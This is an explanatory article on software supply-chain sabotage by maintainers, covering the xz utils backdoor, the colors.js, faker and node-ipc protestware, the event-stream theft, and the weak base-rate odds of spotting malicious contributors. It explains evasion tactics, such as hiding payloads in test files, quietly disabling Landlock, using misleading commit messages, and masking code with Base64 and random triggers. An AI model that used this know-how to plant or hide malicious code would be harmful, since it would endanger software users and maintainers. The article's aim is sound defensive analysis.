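| 22 January | Add two test files for RISC-V, a type of processor | First preparation for the backdoor |
| 23 January | Use a smaller dictionary size in those files | Changed the backdoor material |
| 23 February | Add more test files | Added the hidden scripts and compiled code |
| 26 February | Improve the check for Landlock | Disabled Landlock in one way of building xz |
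| 8 March | Fix errors reported by Valgrind | Hid the real cause of the errors |
| By 9 March | Correct typos, add a test and update test files (four commits) | Updated the backdoor |

The commit messages in a log that oogali (2024) posted as *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* were ordinary. One described the RISC-V update as increasing code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Collin had unwittingly supplied one of the excuses by mentioning the dictionary size, a compression setting. He later wrote that this gave Jia Tan a good reason to change something in the backdoor.

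Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it does not need. The xz command can use it to limit the damage from a malicious input file. The build checks whether a system supports Landlock by trying to compile a tiny program. Jia Tan's new version of this program had a stray full stop on a line of its own, so it could never compile. The build therefore treated Landlock as unavailable and continued without a warning.

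Jia Tan's explanation was that the old check looked only for one file and could wrongly report that Landlock was available. Collin confirms that he and Jia Tan had discussed the need for a better check. On 30 March, after the discovery, Collin removed the full stop with the message "It never enabled it", which Velvindron (2024) quoted on the oss-security list.

The sabotage probably affected few people, if any. sjw (2024), on the same list, found the full stop only in version 5.6.1, and only in the files for CMake, one of two systems for building xz. sjw knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake. Cox places the error in the other build system and dates it 28 February, but the commit is dated 26 February and supports sjw's account. The purpose of the sabotage is still unclear. Landlock protects the xz command, but the backdoor was in the library, so Cox suspects that Jia Tan was preparing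 for something else.

Valgrind is a tool that reports memory errors in running programs. On 4 March, it began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions in the function where the backdoor started. Freund attributed these errors to a wrong assumption in the backdoor's code about how memory was laid out.

A real bug made the Valgrind errors easier to explain away. Gentoo had seen crashes in xz since 24 February, although its sshd did not load the library. The crashes apparently came from the ifunc code itself, and Jia Tan committed two genuine fixes for them on 5 March. Another commit on 8 March was supposed to fix the Valgrind errors, but Cox calls it an effective misdirection. Jia Tan actually fixed them a day later by replacing the two test files that contained the backdoor.

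Jia Tan had to explain why finished test files needed replacing. The commit message said the originals had been made with random data from Jia Tan's machine and added, "To better reproduce these files in the future, a constant seed was used". A seed is the starting number of a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same output. Making test files reproducible is good practice, so the explanation sounded responsible.

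The hidden script in version 5.6.1, released the same day, also searched the test files for additional scripts. Jia Tan could therefore have changed the attack later by adding a new test file, without having to rewrite an old one and explain why.

### Racing systemd and lobbying distributions

On 29 February, five days after the release of xz 5.6.0, a developer proposed that systemd load its compression libraries only when needed, to shrink the system image used during startup. The change, which systemd's developers accepted on 5 March, would also have kept liblzma out of sshd.

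Solar Designer suggested that the proposed systemd change may have made the attackers act more quickly. The first backdoored release came before the proposal, so the proposal cannot explain its timing unless the attackers had noticed two earlier mentions of the idea in late January. It could explain why they hurried to repair the backdoor and get the new version into distributions. The systemd change was still unreleased in late March, so a distribution that took the new xz but kept the older systemd would have remained exposed.

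Przymus and Durieux suggest another reason for the timing: Red Hat and Debian were preparing releases. The two explanations could both be true, and no message from the attackers explains the timing.

On 27 February, Jia Tan was already emailing Richard W.M. Jones to get the new xz into Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen reappeared after months of absence and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1. Other accounts with no visible history supported the request, much as Kumar and Ens had supported a change of maintainer in 2022. Debian updated on 27 March. The next day, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take the new version from Debian.

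### Freund notices slow logins

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's development version, and that Valgrind reported errors. He then timed a login attempt with a nonexistent username, which took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one.

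The delay occurred because the backdoor searched sshd's memory for the functions it needed. When Freund started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared, because the backdoor did little in an ordinary terminal session. He got around this by imitating the conditions of a normal start. Then he recorded the processor's path through the code with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged.

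Freund first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the altered build script in the archives that xz itself had released. He suspected that the committer was involved. An intruder could have taken over the committer's computer, but he thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. He therefore did not report the problem to xz. He alerted Debian and a private list for distributions on 28 March, and posted his findings publicly on oss-security the next day.

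He wrote in his post that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and that he had not yet worked out exactly what the backdoor allowed. Florian Weimer had already extracted the compiled code for separate study, and Vegard Nossum had written a script to help people check their machines.

Freund found the backdoor partly by luck, as Przymus and Durieux say, but also because the attackers made mistakes. The attackers had fixed the Valgrind errors, or tried to, but the delay remained.

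### Which distributions had shipped it

The affected versions had mostly reached people who test upcoming software:

| Distribution | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Testing, unstable and experimental | Stable |
| Fedora and Red Hat | Fedora Rawhide and pre-release Fedora 40 | Fedora 38 and 39, Red Hat Enterprise Linux |
| openSUSE and SUSE | Tumbleweed and MicroOS, 7 to 28 March | Leap, SUSE Linux Enterprise |

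Bonaccorso (2024) reported in Debian's *xz-utils security update* that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. In LinuxSecurity's copy of the advisory, the range of suspect packages starts with one uploaded on 1 February, three weeks before Jia Tan added the main backdoor files.

Red Hat's *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* (2024) included an assessment that the backdoor had not taken effect in Fedora 40. In a comment under Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094*, Michael Catanzaro replied that Fedora 40 had been affected. The confusion probably arose because the builds differed. Fedora's packagers had turned off ifunc in a later build of 5.6.0 to fix build problems, which appears to have accidentally disabled the backdoor.

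A system could have the affected version without having a working backdoor. A UAE Cyber Security Council alert listed Arch Linux and a development version of Alpine among the distributions that might contain that version. But Arch's sshd did not load liblzma, and the hidden script activated the backdoor only in Debian-type and Red Hat-type packages.

The backdoor could have spread much further. Fedora 40 was the starting point for the next major version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and Fedora Magazine estimated that if the backdoor had been found two or three months later, it would have reached that system and several related ones.

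### After the discovery

Distributions returned to older versions of xz within days, and Debian stopped its build machines on 30 March to reinstall them. In *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, Meissner (2024) advised Tumbleweed users whose SSH service was reachable from the internet to reinstall their systems, because they probably could not tell from the machine itself whether anyone had broken in. He also recommended replacing any passwords and keys stored on them. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

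GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and disabled the repository. This stopped further downloads, but it also cut investigators off from the discussions there, as sjw complained. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April, and the repository was available again a week later.

After reviewing Jia Tan's commits, Collin released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024. He decided against rewriting the repository's history, so it still contains the malicious test files, which can set off antivirus programs. A long-standing contributor from Gentoo became the second main maintainer. The project is still active. heise's *XZ Utils 5.8.3* reported a security update in 2026 for an unrelated flaw.

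In August 2025 Binarly reported that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still available on Docker Hub, the main public collection of Docker images. A Docker image packages a program with a small operating system, and developers often build new images on top of older ones. Binarly found 24 more images with the backdoor that other people had built on top of those 12. Four of the 24 were the newest version of their image, so anyone who downloaded one without choosing a version could have received the backdoor.

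The true number is probably higher, because Binarly checked only a small, hand-picked part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked only at Debian-based images and did not search for further images built on the 24. The danger is limited, however, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container (a running copy of the image) in which somebody had started the SSH server. Binarly asked Debian to remove its 12 images. Debian kept them as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, and said people should use current images instead.

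## What did the maintainers of colors.js and node-ipc do to their own packages?

Marak Squires and Brandon Nozaki Miller already ran the JavaScript packages they sabotaged in early 2022, unlike Jia Tan, who worked on xz for more than a year before gaining commit access. Squires and Miller could each publish new versions on npm without asking anyone. Squires maintained colors.js, which prints coloured text in a terminal, and faker.js, which generates realistic fake data for testing software. Miller maintained node-ipc, which lets programs exchange messages.

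### Squires's complaint about unpaid work

In November 2020 Squires announced on GitHub that he would stop supporting companies of any size with free work. Computing's *Open source dev sabotages own library to target Russian and Belarusian users* quotes him as telling them to "send me a six figure yearly contract or fork the project". Forking means copying a project's code and developing the copy separately, which open-source licences allow.

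He gave more detail five months later in a blog post, *Monetizing open source is problematic* (2021). He had worked on faker for over a decade, and most of the donations came from fellow developers, not from the companies that used it, so he built a paid online version, Faker Cloud. Two engineers from Retool, a startup with $75 million in funding, signed up and tried it. Three weeks later Retool launched a free service that, by his account, did exactly the same thing and loaded its sample pictures from his site.

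Retool did give faker $500 a month, which made it the project's second-largest sponsor. Squires offered to sell the project to Retool, whose chief executive expressed interest and then stopped replying. The Register's *JavaScript dev deliberately screws up own popular npm packages* (2022) reported that the company had not responded to questions about this account. Squires also wrote in his post that even a small disruption to an open-source tool could cost millions of dollars in lost time.

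The complaint applies more to faker than to colors. Squires had not committed any code to colors since February 2018, according to Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2022), and a developer called DABH had maintained it since then.

### An empty package and an endless loop

In early January 2022 Squires removed the code from faker's repository with the commit message "endgame". He replaced the project's introduction with a question about the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who killed himself after prosecutors charged him with downloading millions of academic articles. He also published faker 6.6.6 on npm with no source code in it. Faker (2022), a statement by the developers who later took over the project, dates the sabotage to 4 January. Ben Josef (2022) dates the repository change to 5 January in *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker*, a post for the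 security company Snyk.

Squires sabotaged colors next. GitHub Advisory Database's *Infinite loop causing Denial of Service in colors* (2022) lists three affected versions, 1.4.1, 1.4.2 and 1.4.44-liberty-2, published between 7 and 9 January. Users saw the word LIBERTY, an American flag drawn in text characters, and then an endless stream of Zalgo text, which has so many accent marks piled on it that it looks corrupted. An infinite loop counting up from 666 produced the stream. It started as soon as a program loaded colors and kept the program from doing its own work.

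Ben Josef's copy of the loop and the one in the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2021-23567 Detail*) both have an extra semicolon. JavaScript rejects such a line as an error, so at least one of the three versions may have crashed instead of looping, which would have made the package just as useless.

Squires then opened a mock bug report on GitHub, *Zalgo issue with v1.4.44-liberty-2 release*, and promised a fix soon. When users asked him to go back to the last working version, he said it would be better to solve the actual problem. Later he wrote that he had to prepare soup for church and suggested that other maintainers might help. One developer replied that Squires seemed to have removed them from the repository. According to NVD, too, the other maintainers' access had apparently been revoked to stop them from repairing the package. If so, Squires used his administrator powers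 as well as his commit access, and DABH, who had been doing the maintenance, could not undo the change.

### What stopped working

Colors had over 20 million downloads a week, and Ben Josef counted 18,962 npm packages that depended on it directly. At least 42,000 more depended on it through another package, according to *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), on the programming blog research!rsc. Faker had between 2 and 2.4 million downloads a week and more than 2,500 direct dependents.

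These numbers measure how many people the change could have reached. By 9 January, users and automated systems had downloaded version 1.4.1 of colors 95,397 times. That figure is a better measure of its spread, but it is not a count of victims, because one build system can download the same package many times a day. Projects with confirmed problems included the testing tool Jest, the Node.js Open CLI Framework, and Amazon's Cloud Development Kit (aws-cdk), which developers use to set up cloud services. Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* describes developers on these projects asking whether an outsider had hijacked colors.

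Most of the damage was lost time, but some of it affected security. In *Build broken due to update of "colors" package*, on GitHub, a user pointed out that another project's release, which contained a security fix, appeared to be stuck because the new version of colors had broken its automated build.

### Miller's file-overwriting code

Two months later, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Miller used node-ipc for a political protest. The package had about a million downloads a week. On 7 March 2022 he published version 10.1.1 with code that did the following each time a program loaded it:

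1. It waited for up to a second, then drew a random number that decided whether to continue.
2. It asked an online service which country the machine's internet address belonged to.
3. If the country's name contained "russia" or "belarus", it searched the current folder, the two levels above it, and then the whole disk.
4. It tried to replace the contents of every file it found with a heart emoji.

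The code could damage only files that the program had permission to change, and it ignored errors. Miller had written the country names, folder paths and the service's address in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits. Anyone can decode Base64, but a reviewer who searched the file for "russia" would have found nothing. According to Snyk's *Alert* (2022), the package's documentation did not mention the new behaviour.

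Version 10.1.2 followed about ten hours later with almost no change except the number. Roughly five hours after that, Miller published 10.1.3, which removed the destructive code. The same day he released version 11.0.0, which used his new package, peacenotwar, to put a text file with a message about the war on the user's desktop. The documentation for version 11 did mention peacenotwar.

An IP address shows only roughly where someone is. In a comment on a Krebs on Security (2022) report, a reader from the security company ThreatSTOP warned that the location check would make errors and quite likely hit some people in Ukraine by mistake.

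### A trigger that fired in 37.5% of loads

In the random step, the code multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by 4, rounded the result to the nearest whole number, and stopped if the rounded number exceeded 1. Values below 1.5 round to 0 or 1, so the chance that the code continued was 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%.

A machine in Russia that loaded the package once had a 62.5% chance of escaping damage. After five loads the chance fell to about 9.5% (0.625^5), assuming the location service answered each time. The random draw did little to protect users who ran the package regularly, but it made the cause of the damage harder to find.

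Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch this because they check whether a package does its job, and node-ipc still passed messages between programs. Whether the code destroyed files depended on the country, so a developer in Germany or the United States could have run the tests repeatedly without losing any. Even someone watching the network traffic would have seen no request to the location service in 62.5% of runs.

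A test run on a machine in Russia might have failed, but many build services start each run on a fresh copy of the system, and the next run would usually have passed. Developers often dismiss such failures as temporary faults. Reading the code was a more reliable check than running it. Snyk considered the outgoing connection and the encoded text reason enough to raise an alarm.

### How the changes reached people who had approved nothing

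An npm version has three numbers. By convention, a new first number means that the release may break existing programs, and a change in the second or third means that they should keep working. A developer who lists a dependency as "^1.4.0" accepts version 1.4.0 and anything newer below 2.0.0, while "1.4.0" accepts only that version. Because npm normally picks the newest allowed version, a maintainer's choice of number largely determines who receives a release:

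| Release | Content | Example of a range that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| faker 6.6.6 | No code | None that began at 5.x, such as ^5.5.3 |
| colors 1.4.1 | Endless loop | ^1.4.0 |
| node-ipc 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 | File-overwriting code | ^10.1.0 |
| node-ipc 11.0.0 | Desktop message | None that began at 9.x or 10.x |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 | Desktop message | ^9.2.1 |

Colors 1.4.1 was numbered as a patch release, so projects whose version ranges accepted patches received it automatically. The version with "liberty" in its name probably spread less through ranges, because npm treats a version with that kind of suffix as a prerelease, and ordinary ranges exclude prereleases.

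If someone installed aws-cdk that weekend, npm fetched the sabotaged version of colors, because Amazon's developers had earlier chosen to accept a range of versions that included newer ones. Neither those developers nor the user, who had asked only for aws-cdk, had seen or tested the new version. As research!rsc points out, careful operators of large systems instead test a change first and then introduce it gradually.

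Lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency, protected some projects when they rebuilt their own software. They did not protect people who installed those projects as tools, because npm ignores a package's own lock file when somebody else installs the package. Every new user could therefore get a broken copy of a tool that still worked for its maker.

Automatic updating may also explain node-ipc 10.1.2. Snyk suggests that Miller changed the version number to trigger tools that update dependencies when a new version appears. This is a guess, but the release had no other evident purpose.

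### Vue.js got the message file

The command-line tool for Vue.js, a popular framework for building websites, depended on node-ipc through two other packages. Both accepted only node-ipc 9.x, so neither could have picked up 10.1.1 or 10.1.2, the versions with the code that wiped files. These version ranges don't support Krebs on Security's report that the tool contained that code.

On 15 March, Miller added peacenotwar to the older 9.x series in version 9.2.2. This affected Vue's tool, and people who used it found a file called WITH-LOVE-FROM-AMERICA.txt on their desktops. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, had also distributed 9.2.2 with its software. Unity released a fix on 16 March, and Vue's developers published corrected versions.

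Version 9.2.2 also listed colors as a dependency and accepted any version of it. Snyk describes this as pulling in the sabotaged code. But npm had removed the bad versions of colors by then (Sonatype, *'Faker' npm Library Gets New Home After Dev Throws in the Towel*), so new installations should have received a clean one.

### Did anyone lose files?

The published code shows that node-ipc 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 could destroy data. Vice's *Open Source Maintainer Sabotages Code to Wipe Russian, Belarusian Computers* quotes Miller as saying "There was no actual code to wipe computers". That is false, at least if wiping includes overwriting people's files.

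He also told ITPro, for *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'*, that as far as he knew no computers had been harmed. That claim is harder to settle. ITPro mentions a school student who claimed to have lost a hard drive's contents, and an unconfirmed report from someone who claimed to work for an American non-governmental organization in Belarus and said the code had erased thousands of messages documenting human rights abuses. Snyk was certain that the code had affected some users and pointed to reports in public repositories, but those reports don't independently prove the damage. Given the number of downloads, it would be surprising if nobody in the two countries had loaded the package in those 15 hours, but the number who did is unknown.

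The confirmed harm therefore consists of unwanted files on the desktops of Vue and Unity users and the work of removing the package, which is less than one would expect from the headlines.

GitHub's advisory for the destructive versions of node-ipc, republished as OSV's *GHSA-97m3-w2cp-4xx6* (2022), rated them 9.8 out of 10, or critical. Colors received 7.5, or high, in OSV's *GHSA-gh88-3pxp-6fm8* (2022). The colors score covers only loss of service, while the node-ipc score also covers damage to data. Both scores measure how severe the effects could be on an affected machine, not how many machines were affected. Colors probably disrupted far more people despite its lower score.

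### What npm and GitHub did

GitHub runs npm, so one company controlled both the repositories and the registry. According to Gizmodo's *An Open-Source Developer Just Caused a Whole Lot of Chaos*, Squires tweeted on 6 January that npm had reverted to an earlier version of faker and that GitHub had suspended his access to all his projects. Yet he published the bad versions of colors over the next few days and discussed them on GitHub, so he must have kept or quickly regained enough access to sabotage a second package.

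GitHub later told The Register that it had removed the malicious packages, suspended the account under npm's rules on malware, and published a security advisory. In the advisory, GitHub told users to return to colors 1.4.0. Sonatype could still open Squires's GitHub page and concluded that the suspension had been temporary. He also remained the owner of both packages on npm.

Other developers provided the longer-term fix. Eight engineers started a new version of faker under a different name, and left the $11,652.69 in earlier donations to Squires and his fellow maintainer. DABH's fork of colors now has nearly 44 million downloads a week, according to DepScope's *@colors/colors*. But *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 15% of the 146 dependent repositories it examined had abandoned colors.js.

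The response to node-ipc was milder. The two destructive versions disappeared from npm, but Snyk could not tell whether npm or Miller had marked them as deprecated, which warns people not to use them. Version 11 stayed available, according to Vumetric's *BIG sabotage* (2022). GitHub published its advisory on 16 March, more than a week after Miller had removed the code. Miller could still edit the project's page when Vice wrote about him.

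In May 2026, somebody published three versions of node-ipc that stole passwords and access keys. The security company Corgea reports that the versions came from a maintainer account with publishing rights, and calls the incident a package compromise. Corgea does not link them to the 2022 protest.

### How the two maintainers explained themselves

Squires never gave a clear reason. When The Register asked him for comment, he replied "brb soup". Sonatype could not get a definite answer either, and inferred from the history of both projects that he wanted companies to pay, fork the code or fix it themselves. His earlier complaints make this plausible, but they don't explain the American flag or the references to Swartz, and he had demanded a contract more than a year earlier.

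Miller described peacenotwar as a non-violent protest against Russia's aggression and as a lesson in why developers should control their dependencies. PortSwigger's *NPM maintainer targets Russian users with data-wiping 'protestware'* reports that when users objected, he replied that they were free to stay on a version without it. *In War and Peace* (2022) quotes him defending the module as "public, documented, licensed and open source".

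This is a fair description of version 11, but not of 10.1.1, which contained encoded text and whose documentation did not mention the new code. Users can also follow the advice to choose versions carefully only if they know what each version contains. In *Open source 'protestware' harms Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative similarly called messages against the war a non-violent and creative form of protest, but treated the code meant to wipe data as a different matter. Whether an owner is entitled to add even the messages is a separate question.

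### Compared with xz

Squires's sabotage was the least hidden of the three. He made it under his own name, its effects showed on the screen, and users found the cause within hours, though his mock bug report and the apparent removal of other maintainers delayed a repair. The xz backdoor could work only if nobody noticed it. Miller's first two versions were closer to xz than to colors, since he disguised the code and limited it to certain countries, but he made far less effort than Jia Tan to hide it. Miller's code was in the public repository, where anyone who knew where to look could read it.

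The motives also differ. Miller wanted people to notice the war, and Squires apparently wanted companies to notice unpaid work. Jia Tan's aim is unknown, but a backdoor that only the holder of one key can use is suited to secret access, not protest. These motives also affected whom each attack hurt. The loop in colors hit anyone who installed the package, including volunteers with no more money than Squires. Miller chose his targets by country, so a Russian opponent of the war was as exposed as a supporter. The holder of the xz key could have selected individual servers.

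Recovery was easiest with colors, because going back to version 1.4.0 got a program running again. Removing node-ipc did not restore overwritten files, so anyone without a backup would have lost them for good. An administrator could remove the xz library and still not know whether someone had already broken into the machine.

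## Can a malicious maintainer be recognised in advance?

In hindsight, the xz takeover looks suspicious from its first months, when strangers pressed Collin to step aside and a willing newcomer was available. A warning sign is useful only if someone can use it before the malicious release without driving away honest volunteers.

### The alert of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, 17 days after the xz backdoor became public, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects such as jQuery and Node.js, jointly warned that the attack might not be an isolated incident. The heads of the two foundations wrote the warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024).

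The OpenJS Foundation received a series of similar emails under different names, with overlapping email addresses linked to GitHub. The senders urged it to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, which they did not specify. They also wanted to become maintainers of the project, although they had hardly been involved in it before. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its team noticed a similar pattern in two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Nobody learned what the senders would have done with access, so they may have been attackers or just pushy users.

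Ginn and Arasaratnam list eight warning signs. Some concern people, such as a little-known person who pursues a maintainer in a friendly but aggressive way, or unknown accounts that endorse a newcomer. Others concern code, such as files that people cannot read. They also advise maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, because attackers exploit a sense of duty. Here is how the main signs fit the known cases:

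| Warning sign | xz utils | event-stream (2018) | colors.js and node-ipc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown person seeks maintainer rights | Yes, with strangers asking on Jia Tan's behalf | Yes, as a friendly offer | No, both men already had them |
| Unknown accounts give support | Yes | None reported | No |
| False urgency | Yes | None reported | No |
| Unreadable files or disguised code | Yes | Yes, in a second package | node-ipc only |

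The signs fit the xz attack best, which is expected because several of the alert's examples come from it. Squires had given a different kind of warning when he threatened to stop working for free, but many unpaid maintainers complain about companies and very few break their own packages.

### A stranger offers to help

The event-stream attacker got commit access without a pressure campaign. The package's owner, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 npm packages and had lost interest in this one, which still had about 1.5 million downloads a week. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user called right9ctrl approached him in August or early September 2018, offering to help maintain the package and to add a feature that Tarr had said in 2015 he would welcome. Tarr gave right9ctrl commit access and full publishing rights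 on npm.

Six harmless commits followed, including some new usage examples and a release. On 9 September, right9ctrl added the promised feature through a dependency, flatmap-stream, and allowed a range of its versions. The malicious version came out on 5 October and fell within that range.

The code was meant for Copay, an app that stores Bitcoin, and had no effect in other programs. It stole the private keys of accounts that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay confirmed that its versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. On 29 October a developer reported an unexpected warning about an outdated function that the malicious code used. Three weeks later another developer suspected an attack, and npm removed the package on 26 November.

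Tarr defended his decision that same day in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). He wrote that he got nothing from maintaining the package and that right9ctrl had looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". He had shared publishing rights with other people before, and said this was common in the npm community.

Handing a project to a lone newcomer has also saved many projects. *How open source projects change hands* (2026) cites a study by Avelino and colleagues of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 16% of which had lost all their core developers. Of those, 41% survived, and 86% of the survivors, roughly 110 projects, were each rescued by a single new developer. A rule against such handovers would have stopped right9ctrl, but it would also have prevented most of these rescues.

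### Programs that look for suspicious contributors

Ginn and Arasaratnam concede that such attacks are hard to detect with software because they exploit trust. Researchers have still tried to detect them, using the records contributors leave on GitHub and mailing lists.

*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool, built before the xz attack, that rates commits without examining what the code does. It checks whether a commit is unusually large, touches sensitive files, changes files its author does not normally edit, or is linked to rejected pull requests. It also labels the author as trusted or untrusted, based on details such as the age of the account, the number of commits and the time since the first one. The tool raises an alarm only when several factors look suspicious together.

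Anomalicious, a tool that looks for suspicious commits using only commit logs and repository metadata, found 53.33% of the malicious commits in 15 repositories infected with malware. In most of them it flagged less than 1% of all commits, which is a useful result from so little information. But the tool also considers whether a commit's author is trusted, and this would probably have made Jia Tan's commits look less suspicious. By February 2024, his account was three years old and had two years of accepted work in xz.

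Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched for Jia Tan's pattern in other projects. The data covered xz and 19 other projects that systemd uses directly or indirectly, and Nealon ran two searches:

- **Merging one's own work soon after joining.** Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without anyone else's review. Nealon kept those who had first done so within 24 months of their first commit, then removed people who had joined more than four years ago and some unusual cases. Four people remained.
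- **Writing a large share of the code in a short time.** Jia Tan had written 17.4% of the commits in xz while being present for 12.5% of its history. Nealon looked for anyone with more than 5% of a project's commits and less than 20% of its history. After the same four-year cut, four people remained.

Each list contained Jia Tan and three people whom Nealon found no reason to suspect. One person besides Jia Tan was on both lists, and had become a project's principal maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. Another had contributed for years under an email address that GitHub did not connect to their current account.

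A person could check four names quickly. But Nealon chose the limits after seeing Jia Tan's figures, so we would expect the searches to find Jia Tan. The test is more useful for estimating false alarms. The first search flagged three of the 39 other people who had merged their own unreviewed work, or about 8%. This rate is more informative than the share flagged among all 1,996 contributors, most of whom had never merged anything of their own.

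The first search also works only after a newcomer has received the power to merge. In xz, that would still have been 14 months before Jia Tan added the backdoor. An investigator who followed up the warning during those months would have found mostly sound code and an existing maintainer who vouched for Jia Tan.

Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, combine more kinds of evidence. From xz's commits, GitHub issues and mailing list, they measured:

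- **The size of changes.** Jia Tan changed 132 lines per file on average, against 47 for Collin.
- **Influence.** They drew a network of authors and the files each had edited, and calculated how central Jia Tan was in it. The figure peaked around the time of the malicious commits.
- **Working hours.** The backdoor commits came at unusual times of day, but so had some harmless ones.
- **Tone and writing style.** A program rated how positive or negative Jia Tan's messages were. Another sorted the messages by features such as punctuation and sentence length, and they separated best into two groups, which might mean two authors.

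All of these have innocent explanations. Large changes and growing influence are to be expected from anyone who takes over most of a project's work. The sorting method produces as many groups of messages as the researcher requests, and one person may well write differently when planning a release than when answering a bug report. Welsh and colleagues also link the negative messages to the pressure on Collin, but most of those messages date from mid-2023 onwards, and the known pressure emails had ended a year earlier.

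Their paper sets out a research plan, and they have not tested the method on any other project, so nobody knows how many honest maintainers it would flag. Sensibly, they propose using the signals to select files for closer testing rather than to accuse anyone. The selected files would be those where one author's influence and that author's relations with other developers had both changed markedly.

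### Honest people who look the same

Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could have reliably identified Jia Tan in advance. In hindsight they find a few oddities, such as rapid changes in skill and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but they call such behaviour "often indistinguishable" from that of keen and capable contributors. A maintainer who examines every helpful newcomer with suspicion will lose some of them, and an overworked project needs their help.

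Even after an attack, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. According to Przymus and Durieux's timeline, GitHub suspended Collin, the innocent maintainer, along with Jia Tan on 28 March 2024. Investigators already had the malicious code by then, which is far stronger evidence than an odd pattern of commits. GitHub either could not tell which of the two was responsible or did not wait to find out.

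Suspending Collin's account was defensible as an emergency measure, since he might have been an accomplice or the attacker might have controlled his account too. But it shut the person who knew xz best out of the project's official home for five days. A similar suspension based only on a statistical warning, with no malicious code found, would be much harder to justify.

### One flagged person in 550

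The chance that a flagged maintainer is malicious depends on how common malicious maintainers are. The nearest thing to a count is a public list of software supply chain attacks kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects. CNCF currently labels 8 of the 96 entries (about 8%) "Malicious Maintainer": xz; node-ipc; colors and faker; event-stream; coa and rc; ua-parser-js; The Great Suspender; and acroread.

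Some of the eight may not involve rightful holders of commit rights, because the definition in CNCF's *Types of Supply Chain Compromise* also covers account theft. Four clearly do: xz, event-stream, node-ipc, and colors and faker. The true number could also be higher, since CNCF's "Source Code" category includes deliberate manipulation by developers. CNCF's *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* aims to collect many kinds of attack, not every attack, so the list is not a representative sample.

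More importantly, the list leaves out honest maintainers, so it can't show what share of maintainers are malicious. That share must be tiny, given that the list goes back to 1975 and contains only eight such cases, while npm alone had over a million packages by 2021.

The effect of such rarity is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 1 new maintainer in 10,000 is malicious, and a test catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones:

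| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| New maintainers | 1 | 9,999 |
| Flagged, on average | 0.9 | about 500 |

The test flags about 501 people, of whom 0.9 are malicious on average, so only about 1 flagged person in 550 is malicious even though the test sounds accurate. A false-positive rate of 5% is not too high to assume, since Nealon's first search flagged about 8% of the comparable honest group.

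The test flags 90% of malicious people and 5% of honest ones, so a flag raises the odds that someone is malicious about 18-fold. The odds remain low because they were very low to begin with. A second test of the same quality would raise the probability of malice to about 1 in 32 for people flagged by both, but only if the two tests made their mistakes independently. Nealon's searches did not seem to, because the same innocent newcomer appeared on both lists. Someone who takes over a project honestly will tend to look unusual on several measures at once.

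The share of people who are malicious also varies with the situation. If 1 in 100 of the strangers who insistently demand control of a popular package were malicious, about 1 in 6 of those flagged by the same test would be malicious. OpenJS was therefore sensible to refuse its correspondents, whatever their intentions. Refusing access to a stranger also does much less harm than expelling a maintainer.

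### Judging the change instead

Given these odds, it is better to examine what people submit than to guess what they are like. Wrongly suspecting a volunteer can ruin their reputation and deprive a project of its only helper, which is far worse than somebody spending an hour reading a harmless change.

Past attacks were also detected through signs in the software rather than suspicion of the maintainer. A warning message exposed the event-stream attack, and slow logins exposed the one on xz. In June 2026 an attacker adopted more than 400 abandoned packages in the AUR, a collection of build recipes contributed by Arch Linux users. *How open source projects change hands* reports that the attacker added a line to each recipe that installed password-stealing software. The previous maintainers were gone, so nobody was there to judge the newcomer, but a user noticed the odd line in the recipe for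 a virtual-reality streaming tool.

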